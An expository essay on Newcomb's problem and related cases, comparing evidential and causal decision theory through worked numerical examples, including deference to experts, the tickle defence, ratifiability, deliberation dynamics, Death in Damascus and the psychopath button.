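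A predictor's hit rate is a fact about a population, and it enters neither the EDT nor the CDT calculation until the chooser believes it applies to her. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists call their probabilities subjective but rarely separate them formally from objective ones. He adds a variable to the theory for the agent's own model of the world. An EDT agent uses this model to maximize expected utility conditional on her act, while a CDT agent uses it to maximize the utility she would expect if something outside the system set her act.

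### Deferring to someone who knows better

People often adopt an expert's probability as their own. In symbols, the principle is

Cr(X | the expert's probability for X is x) = x.

Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes two reasons for deferring to someone else's probability. A "database-expert" deserves trust because she knows more, and an "analyst-expert" because she is better at judging how one proposition bears on another. For example, a nurse who has read a patient's test results is a database-expert about the patient, while a statistician who has not seen them but knows how often each result goes with the disease is an analyst-expert. A patient who knows his own result should use the statistician's probability of disease given that result, rather than her figure for patients in general.

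Suppose an expert tells the chooser that the box is full with probability 0.9. She can use 0.9 for both acts only if three conditions hold. First, the figure must be about the box, which rules out f unless she also knows the filling rule. Second, the expert must know everything relevant that the chooser knows. A bystander who has read the predictor's file may meet this condition, but the chooser could have private information, including what she learns by watching her own inclinations. Third, the expert must weigh the relevant evidence at least as well as she would.

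If we grant all of this, the chooser's credence that the box is full should be 0.9 before she chooses. But EDT needs her credence on the supposition that she one-boxes and on the supposition that she two-boxes. The expert gave the 0.9 without having seen the choice, so a database-expert has no advantage on that one item. An analyst-expert can still help by saying how probable a full box is given each act. She might say 0.9 for both, or 0.92 for one-boxing and 0.82 for two-boxing. Deference then requires the chooser to adopt that pair of probabilities, which the original 0.9 doesn't determine.

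The same restriction applies to deferring to objective chance. Under David Lewis's "Principal Principle", a rational person who knows that A has chance x should have credence x in A. As Schwarz explains in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, this cannot hold for every body of evidence. If the evidence includes the fact that A is false, the credence must be zero, whatever x is. Lewis therefore limited the principle to "admissible" evidence. Somebody who knows that a fair lottery filled the box with chance 0.9 should have a credence of 0.9 that it is full, until she gets evidence about the outcome.

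### A box that is full with probability 0.9

Suppose the chooser trusts the figure of 0.9 completely and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she will one-box. In one version of the story, the predictor studied her, settled on a chance of 0.9, and let a lottery decide. She knows this and has no other evidence about the draw. Her choice may be good evidence about what the predictor saw in her, but she already knows the chance to which it led. The known chance screens off her choice from the contents of the box. EDT and CDT then use the same weights:

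one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000.

Both theories advise her to take both boxes.

In another version, the 0.9 comes from a bystander who knows that 900 of every 1,000 people with her file find the box full. The predictor had more information than the file contained. The 1,000 people divide as follows.

| | Box full | Box empty | Total |
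|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 736 | 64 | 800 |
| Take both | 164 | 36 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If nothing else distinguishes her from these people, the box is full with probability 736/800 = 0.92 given that she one-boxes, and 164/200 = 0.82 given that she two-boxes. The bystander's 0.9 is still correct, since 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.9. EDT now compares

one-boxing: 0.92 × $1,000,000 = $920,000

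two-boxing: 0.82 × $1,001,000 + 0.18 × $1,000 = $821,000,

and recommends one box. CDT keeps 0.9 for both acts and recommends two boxes, by the usual $1,000.

The predictor in this version correctly identifies only 36 of the 200 two-boxers, or 18 per cent. But the gap between the two conditional probabilities is 0.10, a hundred times what EDT requires to recommend taking one box at these prizes.

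The contents of the box are equally settled in both versions, and the credence that it is full is 0.9 in both, so the contents being settled cannot explain why EDT changes its advice. EDT agrees with CDT when, given what the agent knows, her choice provides no further evidence about the contents, or so little that it changes the box's expected value by less than $1,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes as long as the choice has no influence on the contents.

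### Two transparent boxes

Screening off is clearest in a version where both boxes are transparent, so the chooser sees whether the million is there before she picks. If it is, the probability of a full box is 1 whichever act she supposes, and under EDT she compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,001,000 for taking both. If it is missing, she compares nothing with $1,000. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend taking both boxes. She has no reason to doubt what she sees, even if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and it is very rare for her to take both boxes when the million is there.

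This is the end point of a gradual change, which appears if her credence in one-boxing stays at 0.8 while q, her credence that the box is full, rises from 0.9 towards 1. If d is the gap between the probabilities of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing, the first of these is q + 0.2d. This cannot exceed 1, so d cannot exceed (1 − q)/0.2. At q = 0.9 the gap could be as large as 0.5. At q = 0.9998 it is at most 0.001, and for any higher q EDT recommends both boxes however skilled the predictor is. EDT can therefore recommend both boxes to a chooser who has not seen the money, if she is sure enough that it is there.

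A credence conditional on an act is undefined when the act has probability zero. *Functional Decision Theory* describes an EDT agent who is certain that she will one-box and so cannot condition on two-boxing. The transparent case needs a fallible predictor for the same reason, since with an infallible one, taking both boxes after seeing a million would have probability zero. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) models a two-step version, "Newcomb with Looking", in which the agent first decides whether to look inside the box. The predictor's error rate in this model must be above zero because every action must have a nonzero probability.

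EDT gives an awkward result when the chooser could look inside the opaque box. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor is a demon, and the chooser is 95 per cent confident in its forecast. Before she decides, the demon threatens to show her the contents unless she pays £100,000. Under EDT, she should pay. If she pays and then one-boxes, she expects £850,000, which is £950,000 less the payment. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Assuming that the demon is just as reliable about choices made after looking, this is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so she expects only £51,000. Under CDT, she should refuse, because she would take both boxes anyway and would gain nothing by paying. The textbook credits the point to a 1982 article by Brian Skyrms. It is odd to pay a large sum to avoid learning something that could not harm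 her, especially when she knows that she would make the same choice whatever she saw.

### Why Lewis held the credences fixed

Lewis's formula for causal value weights each dependency hypothesis K by the unconditional credence Cr(K). He considered what would happen if one used Cr(K | A) instead. The weighted sum would become

Cr(K₁ | A) × u(A and K₁) + … + Cr(Kₙ | A) × u(A and Kₙ),

which is simply V(A), the evidential value. Any difference between the two credences, he wrote, expresses "that news-bearing aspect of the options that we meant to suppress". In the 0.9 example, moving from unconditional to conditional credences adds $20,000 to the value of one-boxing and takes $80,000 from the value of two-boxing. Nothing that either act brings about accounts for any of this $100,000. It reflects only what each act would reveal about money that is already in the box or missing from it.

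Lewis did not deny that acts carry information. According to Gallow's *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news* (2020), the orthodox position is that an act can give an agent information about factors outside her control, but she should ignore that information when she decides. This position rests on an assumption, common among causal theorists and spelled out in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), that a free decision is counterfactually independent of everything that is not in its future. Stalnaker's counterfactual version of CDT relies on this assumption when it gives the forecast the same probability under either act.

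The textbook also presents an argument from expert advice, which it traces to Nozick. In this version of the case, a friend who helped to prepare the boxes can signal whether it would be better to take one or both. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The chooser knows this beforehand, so she can follow the advice without waiting for the signal, or even without having such a friend. The friend is a database-expert who knows everything relevant, and it is hard to see why the chooser should overrule her. A defender of EDT has to reply that the friend compares the acts with the contents fixed, whereas the chooser, who does not know the contents, compares what she expects to find after each act. The signal can't change those expectations, because it would be the same either way. This reply is consistent, but a defender who gives it concedes that EDT recommends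 an act that the chooser knows to be the worse one in light of all the facts.

### Why Horwich and Ahmed use conditional credences

One argument for using conditional credences is that someone deciding between two acts wants to know how things are likely to go if she performs each of them, and Cr(S | A) measures that. *newcomb university* quotes Ahmed (2018), who says that fire will surely burn us and "so too will one-boxing enrich us". On this view, a reliable enough correlation deserves as much confidence as any other regularity on which people act. With conditional credences, the theory also needs no account of causation, a notion Bertrand Russell wanted to remove from philosophy. And as the textbook points out, an act's evidential value is what Jeffrey calls its desirability, so causal theorists have to say that a rational person sometimes picks an act she finds less desirable than an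 available alternative.

Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that ordinary decisions cannot settle the dispute because the two theories give the same results in normal circumstances. He therefore compares them on other grounds, and objects that causal decision theory is more complicated, implies that in some situations every available act would be irrational, and builds in an arbitrary bias about time. He also objects that it separates what an agent ought to do from what she ought to hope for, since an agent who follows the theory should hope to learn that she will one-box and yet should two-box.

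The charge of time bias bears most directly on settled states. CDT holds past facts fixed because the act has no influence on them, and it does the same with future facts the act doesn't influence, such as the result of tomorrow's coin toss. If there is a bias, it comes from the direction of causation. Critics can still ask why causal direction should matter so much to a choice, a question Price takes up below. The split between doing and hoping seems less damaging, since a person may reasonably hope that a medical test comes back clear without thinking that she should tamper with the result.

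Some philosophers think that EDT and CDT are each right about some cases. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support CDT and that other examples, due to Ahmed, support EDT. On his account, an option's merit depends on how probable a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes that option and every fact that her decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. In Newcomb's problem, these facts include the contents of the box.

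### Price's argument from supernatural evidence

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, tries to show that Lewis's treatment of chance conflicts with his treatment of causation. Lewis allowed that evidence from a crystal ball, if there were one, could justify a credence that differs from the known chance. He thought it would be a blunder to have a credence of one half in heads while knowing that the coin is fair and will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses.

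Price then describes a decision problem that uses this exception. God offers the agent a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails. Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. But Satan, who has a reliable crystal ball, truthfully adds that when people like the agent bet on this coin, it lands tails about 99 per cent of the time. Going by this evidence, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis's own policy on crystal balls supports betting on tails.

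Suppose next that the agent may also decline to bet. Satan's information is now conditional, because it concerns only the occasions on which she bets. Price argues that Lewis's theory, which uses unconditional credences, must then use a probability of one half, and so recommends heads. It would be strange if the option of refusing free money changed which bet was better. But to recommend the same bet in both games, Lewis must either choose heads and ignore the crystal ball, or choose tails and treat the news an act conveys as a reason to perform it.

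This step is weaker than it looks. Declining the bet is pointless, so the agent may well expect to accept it. If her credence that she will bet is g, her unconditional credence in heads is 0.01 × g + 0.5 × (1 − g). CDT recommends tails whenever this figure is below one third, which is whenever g exceeds about 0.34. A causal theorist can therefore bet on tails in both games while still using unconditional credences. Price would object, because he thinks that an agent who is still deliberating has no credence about what she will do.

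His last version has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. A fair coin, tossed at midnight after the agent has chosen, determines whether the opaque box will contain $1,000,000 the next day. Tails means it will. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99 per cent of people who take one box and heads for 99 per cent of those who take both. The evidential values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The box's contents are not yet settled when she chooses, but her choice still seems to have no influence on a fair coin, and CDT recommends taking both.

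Price's remedy extends Hall's view of chance. Hall treats chance as an analyst-expert by definition, so chance, given all the evidence, can never conflict with rational credence. On Hall's view, a reliable crystal ball shows that the chances were not what they seemed. Price proposes that causation is likewise an expert on the conditional credences that a deliberating agent needs. B causally depends on A if and only if an expert agent evaluating whether to bring about A would take the probability of B given A to differ from the probability of B. The contents of the opaque box then causally depend on the choice, so CDT recommends one-boxing. Price lets his opponents keep the ordinary notion of causation, but thinks they must then accept that rational choice does not follow causal beliefs in these strange cases. He thinks one should one-box on either notion.

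The analogy is weak at the step from belief to choice. Lewis's exception for crystal balls concerns which credences are rational. EDT and CDT can agree on every credence, conditional and unconditional, and still disagree about which credences should weight the outcomes. Somebody can consistently believe Satan, expect one-boxers to find the million, and hold that this is no reason to leave $1,000 behind. Price asks in reply why causal belief should guide an agent's choices at all if it is not by definition a guide to what she should expect given her acts. He takes Lewis's remark that the debate was "hopelessly deadlocked" as a sign that two-boxers have no answer. But a deadlock counts equally against a definition of causation that only one side is inclined to accept.

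In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow (2022) denies that cases like Price's raise any new problem for CDT. He argues that some of the supposed problems are not problems, others are problems for theories of counterfactuals, and the rest are old problems in a new form. Lewis was less confident. He wrote that he had no firm views about agents who think they may foresee the outcomes of chance processes, and that he found such cases much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb problems.

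Price also limits his conclusion, because he does not want to tell the believer in the smoking gene to give up cigarettes. To separate her case from Newcomb's problem, he imagines assigning people to an act at random. People assigned not to smoke would carry the gene as often as those assigned to smoke, and Price holds that an agent should ignore a correlation that disappears under random assignment. He accepts that a realistic predictor would fail this test, because it could not foresee the draw. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 people would take one box and the other 850 would take both, and that a predictor that cannot foresee the draw is normally right about 77 per cent of each group. It fills the box for about 311 people. If a coin then decided who took one box and who took both, about 31 per cent of those assigned to each choice would find the million, and one-boxing would be worth $1,000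 less than two-boxing. By Price's own test, a chooser facing this predictor should take both boxes, and his argument for one-boxing applies only to a predictor that could foresee the coin.

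## Whether one's own choice is evidence while one is still deciding

Someone who enjoys smoking and believes the tobacco companies' story about the gene can get evidence that she has it before she lights a cigarette, by noticing a craving. If the gene leads to smoking only by producing the craving, then once she has noticed the craving, she learns nothing more about her genes from giving in to it. She therefore considers cancer equally likely whether she smokes or abstains, and EDT recommends smoking. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence of EDT, where the "tickle" is the inner sign that reveals the gene. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey extended it to Newcomb's problem, hoping to show that EDT, properly applied, recommends taking both boxes.

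### The tickle defence

The chooser in Newcomb's problem has no craving to notice. According to Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells argued that a reflective chooser always has what he called a metatickle, a fact about her own beliefs and desires that plays the same role as a craving.

1. The predictor can't see the future, so it must be detecting something that also influences the choice. The forecast and the choice have a common cause.
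2. In a rational person, this cause affects the choice only through her beliefs and desires. It gives her attitudes that make one act look best, and she performs that act.
3. She can find out what those attitudes are by reflecting on them.
4. Once she knows them, her act gives her no further evidence about the common cause, and so none about the forecast.

Her credence that the box is full is therefore the same given either act, and under EDT two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

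Suppose that 500 of 1,000 choosers have attitudes that favour one-boxing and 500 have attitudes that favour two-boxing. The predictor reads these attitudes perfectly and fills the boxes accordingly. In each group, 475 people act on their attitudes and 25 mistakenly do the opposite, and nothing reveals in advance who those 25 will be.

| | Take one box | Take both | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes favour one box | 475 | 25 | full for all 500 |
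| Attitudes favour both | 25 | 475 | empty for all 500 |

The predictor is right about 95 per cent of one-boxers and 95 per cent of two-boxers. Under EDT, a chooser who doesn't know her own attitudes should take one box. But a chooser who knows that she is in the first group can be sure that the box is full whatever she does. Her choice is then between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so under EDT she should take both boxes.

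### A predictor who knows more than the chooser

The first premise is fairly safe to assume for any physical predictor. It fails only in cases like Price's crystal ball, where the forecast is about a future coin toss.

The second premise is much weaker. If the predictor instead foresees one slip in five, perhaps from a tremor that the chooser has never noticed, its accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent. In the first group, all 475 one-boxers still find the million, but only 20 of the 25 two-boxers do, because the predictor foresaw the other five slips. For a chooser who knows that she is in this group, the probability that the box is full is 1 given one-boxing and 0.8 given two-boxing. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $801,000, so EDT recommends one box again. With these prizes, the defence works only if the predictor foresees no more than one slip in a thousand. The defence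 depends much less on the predictor's overall accuracy than on whether the predictor knows anything about her choice that her own attitudes don't reveal.

Lewis attacked the third premise. He granted that no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't tell exactly how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding for ordinary people too, since it requires them to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, and that the fair comparison is between the best versions of the two theories. It is harder to answer Horwich's objection this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that even someone who knows her beliefs and desires may not know how they produce her choices, and may doubt that she chooses by maximizing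 expected utility. Her act could then still give her evidence about the forecast.

Whether the defence applies to Newcomb's problem depends on how one defines the problem. A successful metatickle is the kind of private knowledge that Neal's condition on the chooser rules out. Neal also objects to Eells's assumption that every participant is rational, because perfectly rational participants would all choose alike and would be trivial to predict. On Neal's definition, Eells has shown at most that a fully self-aware agent doesn't face Newcomb's problem. A supporter of EDT who meets a predictor that satisfies Neal's condition should still take one box.

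Price's version of the defence relies on the agent's motives. *Egan and Agents*, by Dohrn, discusses Price's example of Coco, a chocolate lover who suffers from migraines. A "pre-migrainous state" causes both the migraines and the urge to eat chocolate, and the chocolate itself is harmless. Most people who abstain have no urge. If Coco abstained to avoid bad news about whether he is in that state, he would belong to a different group of abstainers, and he has no idea how common the state is among them. Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation and enjoy his chocolate.

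This reasoning is weaker in Newcomb's problem. People who take one box usually do so because one-boxing is a sign that the million is there, so a long record of successful predictions already covers many people with that motive.

### Ratifying a decision

Jeffrey built a related idea into his theory in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He distinguished the final decision to perform an act from the act itself, since something may intervene between the two. Let D(A) be the proposition that the agent has finally decided on A. The act A is ratifiable if

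V(A | D(A)) is at least as great as V(B | D(A)) for every alternative B.

An act A is ratifiable if an agent who learned that she had decided on A would not wish she could do something else instead. Jeffrey proposed that agents should choose ratifiable acts.

Suppose that people's final decisions match their attitudes in the first version of the example, where slips are unforeseeable. A chooser who has decided to take only the opaque box should be certain that it is full. Taking both boxes would then bring her $1,000 more, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, she should be certain that the opaque box is empty, and she should still prefer taking both because $1,000 is better than nothing. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable act, and Jeffrey's rule agrees with CDT without using any causal concepts.

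The agreement disappears if the predictor foresees one slip in five. After a decision to take one box, carrying it out is worth $1,000,000 and slipping is worth $801,000. After a decision to take both, carrying it out is worth $1,000 and slipping is worth $200,000, because the box is full for 5 of the 25 people who decide to take both but end up taking one. One-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable act. Jeffrey's rule, like the tickle defence, requires that the predictor know nothing about the act beyond what the chooser knows when she has decided.

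### Deliberation as a process

The calculations so far hold the chooser's attitudes fixed while she examines them. But once a member of the first group learns that she favours one-boxing, EDT recommends two-boxing. If she changes her mind, she will no longer act on the attitude she discovered. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes a version of Eells's argument that allows for this. In it, a fully rational agent calculates the value of each act, tentatively inclines towards one, and then recalculates with that inclination in mind.

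Brian Skyrms made this process precise and found that it need not lead to the result Eells expected. Let c be the chooser's credence that she will take one box. Under Skyrms's rule, c rises while one-boxing has the higher evidential value, falls while two-boxing does, and stays the same when the two are equal. If reflection never changes the conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the evidential value of one-boxing stays $799,000 higher and c rises towards 1. To test Eells's idea fairly, Skyrms assumed that the gap between the two conditional credences shrinks to zero as the chooser becomes certain of what she will do.

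Suppose, for instance, that

a − b = 3.2 × c × (1 − c),

where a and b are her credences that the box is full given one-boxing and given two-boxing. The gap is 0.8 when she is wholly undecided and zero when she is certain of either act. EDT is indifferent when the gap is 0.001, which happens at c = 0.9997 and at c = 0.0003, to four decimal places. Anywhere between these two values, one-boxing looks better and c rises. Above 0.9997 two-boxing looks better and c falls again. A chooser who starts out undecided therefore ends up 99.97 per cent sure that she will take one box, and stays there. She becomes certain of two-boxing only if she was already more than 99.97 per cent sure of it at the start.

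Eells answered with a model in which the chooser also feels some urgency to decide and so moves away from states of indecision. Huttegger objects that EDT doesn't represent this urgency, so even if the model led to two-boxing, the result would belong to a different theory. He also doubts that urgency alone would push the chooser towards taking two boxes.

### Huttegger's reconciliation

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule but changes the assumption about the gap between a and b. Skyrms assumed that the gap closes only as the chooser becomes certain of an act. Huttegger treats a and b as variables in their own right and assumes that reflection keeps bringing them closer, however undecided she is, until they are equal, after which they stay equal.

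In a simple example, a starts at 0.9 and b at 0.1, and each round of reflection halves the gap between them. After nine rounds the gap is about 0.0016, and one-boxing still looks better by about $560. After the tenth it is about 0.0008, and two-boxing looks better by about $220. The chooser becomes steadily more confident that she will take one box, then grows confident that she will take both. Huttegger proves more generally that, under his two assumptions, deliberation ends with certainty of two-boxing wherever it starts.

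He thinks Skyrms's deliberator stops too soon. When the two acts have equal value, she concludes that she has nothing left to learn, although her act is still evidence about what is in the box. A slight narrowing of the gap would also make two-boxing look better and start her deliberating again.

The predictor can still be right in this model. If the chooser becomes certain that the opaque box is empty as she becomes certain that she will two-box, she ends with a = b = 0. The prediction is then correct, and she leaves with $1,000.

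Huttegger's argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that reflection closes the gap between a and b, and he doesn't claim that it always will. Deliberation can repeat itself without producing information, and a chooser may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by reflecting. She then has no reason to expect a and b to become equal, and she may end up taking one box. Huttegger describes such a person as lacking "integrity", meaning that she doesn't expect her choice to depend only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. He doesn't consider this belief irrational, though he thinks it leaves her in an uncomfortable position.

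It also seems reasonable to believe this about a predictor with a long record. If the predictor has been right about 99 per cent of people who reflected as thoroughly as she has, including those who took one box, the record is evidence that reflection doesn't close the gap. Huttegger has shown that EDT can support two-boxing for an agent who is transparent to herself. A defender of CDT can still object that EDT gives the right advice for the wrong reason, as Howard Sobel said of the tickle defence. Huttegger replies that a causal theorist with hidden motives may also choose correctly for the wrong reasons, because she takes both boxes while believing that something other than her reasons helps to determine what she does.

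Frank Ramsey had made a stronger claim decades earlier. He held that an agent's present choice is never evidence to her about the past, although it may be evidence to other people or to her later self. If he was right, EDT recommends two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem where the box's contents are already settled.

### Whether a deliberator can predict herself

These models assume that someone who is still making up her mind has a credence about what she will do. Isaac Levi denied this, holding that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Wolfgang Spohn had argued for a similar view in 1977. One of their arguments concerns the common practice of measuring a person's credence by what she would pay for a bet. If she would pay up to $3 for a bet that pays $10 if an event happens, her credence in that event is 0.3. Suppose a woman is indifferent between tea and coffee. She would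 pay almost $10 for a bet that pays $10 if she drinks tea, and then drink tea. She would pay just as much for the same bet on coffee. If these prices measured her credences, she would be nearly certain of each drink, and the two credences would add up to almost 2.

Wlodek Rabinowicz criticized Levi's and Spohn's arguments in a 2002 article and concluded that an agent can deliberate about an act and also predict it. The argument about bets works only if credences are tightly linked to betting rates. James Joyce, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, accepts that betting fails to measure a deliberator's credence about her own act, and compares it to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. He concludes that we need another way to measure that credence, and that a deliberator may sensibly have credences about any event, including her own act. Alan Hájek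 defended the same conclusion in 2016. Their position seems right about ordinary life. A man who has ordered the same lunch every Friday for ten years can expect, as he reads the menu, to order it again, and he is still free to order something else.

Levi and Spohn also argued that credences about one's own current choice would be useless, since an agent chooses by comparing the values of the acts and gains nothing by predicting which one she will pick. Whether this is true depends on the decision theory and the problem.

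If a deliberator has no credence about whether she will perform an act A, EDT can't use its standard formula, which calculates conditional credences by dividing by Cr(A). A defender of EDT can instead treat conditional credences as basic. The chooser can then think the box is 90 per cent likely to be full given that she one-boxes, without having any opinion about whether she will one-box. This preserves the simple argument for one-boxing but abandons the models of Skyrms and Huttegger, in which deliberation depends on the agent's credence about the act.

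Without self-prediction, CDT appears to lose less than EDT, because its formula needs only unconditional credences about settled states. Joyce himself makes this point. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser doesn't even need to know how likely the box is to be full, since two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whether it is full or empty. But in other problems CDT's advice depends on what the predictor probably forecast, and the natural way to estimate that is to start from what one is likely to do. CDT's advice can then change while the agent is deliberating. A causal theorist who rules out self-prediction needs another way to make the estimate.

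### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper brought an old story into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death waiting there as planned. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and made an appointment there. The man wants only to survive, and he must decide whether to stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo.

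Suppose that the forecasts are 90 per cent accurate for both choices, and let x be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Death is waiting in Aleppo if he goes and the forecast is right, or if he stays and it is wrong. The probability of this is

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.

CDT holds this figure fixed when comparing the two cities. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, going to Aleppo is worth 0.9 − 0.8x and staying in Damascus is worth 0.1 + 0.8x.

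| x | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Causal value of going | Causal value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The more confident he is that he will go, the better staying looks, and vice versa. If he adjusts x towards whichever act currently looks better, he stops only at x = 0.5, where both acts have equal value under CDT. Neither act is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense, because deciding firmly on either city gives him a reason to prefer the other.

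EDT gives each act a value of 0.1 whatever x is, since Death is probably in whichever city he chooses. If the journey had a small cost, EDT would favor staying. CDT would still not settle the choice, because which act had the higher causal value would depend on x. With a cost of 0.08, the two causal values are equal at x = 0.45.

Causal theorists disagree about whether a rational agent must reach this resting point before acting. Joyce holds that a decision is fully rational only if the agent bases it on all the information available to her, including the evidence her own inclinations provide about the forecast. The man should therefore not act on his first calculation, but once he reaches the resting point he may pick either city. Frank Arntzenius, in a 2008 article, also held that rational deliberation ends in such an equilibrium, with the agent's credence divided between the acts. Brad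 Armendt allows an agent to stop sooner if the drawbacks of further thought are too great.

This seems tolerable in Death in Damascus, since there may be no good option. It is harder to accept in an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where a chooser must take exactly one of three boxes after a demon has predicted her choice.

| | Red predicted | Green predicted | Transparent predicted |
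|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If she thinks the three forecasts equally likely, CDT favours red, worth about £103. Once she inclines towards red, she should expect the demon to have predicted it, and green looks better. With a nearly infallible demon, her credences settle at two thirds that she will take red and one third that she will take green, which gives both boxes a causal value of £110. If either is then permissible, she may take green, although people who take green nearly always get £70, which is £30 less than the transparent box would have paid. EDT recommends red throughout, with an expected value of about £120. A causal theorist can answer that anyone who takes green and finds £70 would have found only £90 in the red box, and that the demon's forecast put her in that poor position,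 but the transparent box would have paid her £100 even with that forecast.

### The psychopath button

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT's trouble goes beyond indecision, because it can recommend a plainly irrational act. In his best-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks Paul should not press it, and Dohrn reports that most of the philosophers he asked who had no training in decision theory agreed.

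Let survival in a world without psychopaths be worth 20, Paul's death −100, and leaving things as they are 0. Suppose the probability that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he presses and 0.02 given that he refrains. The evidential value of pressing is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 20 = −88, which is less than the 0 for refraining, so under EDT he should refrain.

Under CDT, he uses his unconditional credence instead, because pressing the button wouldn't turn him into a psychopath. If he thinks at first that there is a 5 per cent chance he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064. The causal value of pressing is then 0.064 × (−100) + 0.936 × 20, or about 12, so pressing is rational under CDT.

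Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, holds that agents should promote good outcomes even when their acts are evidence of bad outcomes that the acts do not cause, as two-boxing is. Paul's case differs because his pressing the button would be evidence that pressing it will cause his death. That evidence is clearly relevant to a theory concerned with causal consequences.

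The models of deliberation supply one reply. As Paul becomes more inclined to press, he should become more confident that he is a psychopath. Pressing stops looking better than not pressing when his credence that he is a psychopath reaches one sixth, which in this example happens when his credence that he will press is also one sixth. A causal theorist who follows Joyce can therefore say that Paul's first calculation, which favoured pressing, left out evidence he could have gained by thinking a little longer. On this reply, CDT no longer advises Paul to press, but it doesn't make pressing irrational. The two options are equally good according to CDT at the point where his deliberation settles, and on Joyce's view he may then choose either. Anyone who shares Egan's intuition will find that too permissive.

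Ahmed is a critic of CDT, but in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) he argues that Egan's cases don't refute the theory if the familiar Newcomb cases don't, and that they add nothing to any existing case against it. A convinced two-boxer has already accepted that an act can be right even though most people who perform it do badly. The comparison is fair up to a point, but two-boxers know that taking both boxes would be better whatever the predictor did, whereas pressing is better than refraining only if Paul is not a psychopath.

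*Cheating Death in Damascus* is more critical of CDT. It discusses Joyce's extension of the theory to unstable cases, and uses another of Ahmed's examples to argue that CDT's dependency hypotheses leave out something that matters. It proposes a third decision theory to fix this.

### Dohrn's equal credences

If CDT goes wrong about Paul and EDT goes wrong about Coco, neither theory gives the common verdict in both cases. Dohrn tries to get both verdicts from a modified form of EDT. He asks the agent to pick out a feature that the act is evidence for but doesn't influence, and to suppose first that the feature is present and then that it is absent. Whether or not Coco has the pre-migrainous state, EDT treats eating and abstaining as if they differed in how likely he is to have it. He knows they don't, so the comparison is bound to mislead him. EDT's comparison needn't mislead Paul, because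 if he is a psychopath, EDT correctly implies that pressing will kill him and refraining won't.

When the test shows that EDT would mislead, Dohrn replaces the conditional credences with "fictive" ones that are the same for every act. By default, he averages the original credences. Suppose that a migraine is worth −100 to Coco and chocolate is worth 1, and that the state, which always brings a migraine, has probability 0.9 given that he eats and 0.2 given that he abstains. Under ordinary EDT, eating is worth −89 and abstaining −20. With the average of 0.55 for both acts, eating is worth −54 and abstaining −55, so eating is the better choice.

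For Paul, Dohrn uses the same two probabilities and the payoffs above, but subtracts 10 if Paul is a psychopath, whether or not he presses. With the average of 0.55, pressing is worth −51.5 and refraining −5.5. Paul should refrain, because a button he doesn't press can't kill him. However, Dohrn's figures don't quite reproduce Egan's conflict. Paul's initial credence that he is a psychopath is 0.25, at which CDT also favours refraining. With these payoffs, CDT favours pressing only if that credence is below one sixth.

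The proposal is closer to CDT than its name suggests. Dohrn's test depends on which features an act causally influences, and EDT was supposed to avoid relying on causal influence. When there are two acts, averaging the conditional credences gives the unconditional credence of someone who thinks each act equally likely, so the default version of Dohrn's theory amounts to CDT with the agent's credence about her own act set at one half. In Newcomb's problem with R = 0.9, for example, the average credence is 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, the same as for an undecided agent who follows CDT.

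Fixing that credence does prevent the wavering that agents following CDT can face. Dohrn points out that agents following EDT can waver too, if their tendencies are evidence. Coco finds himself inclined to abstain, infers that he probably lacks the state, concludes that chocolate is safe, notices his new inclination to eat it, and starts again. Equal credences would prevent this cycle.

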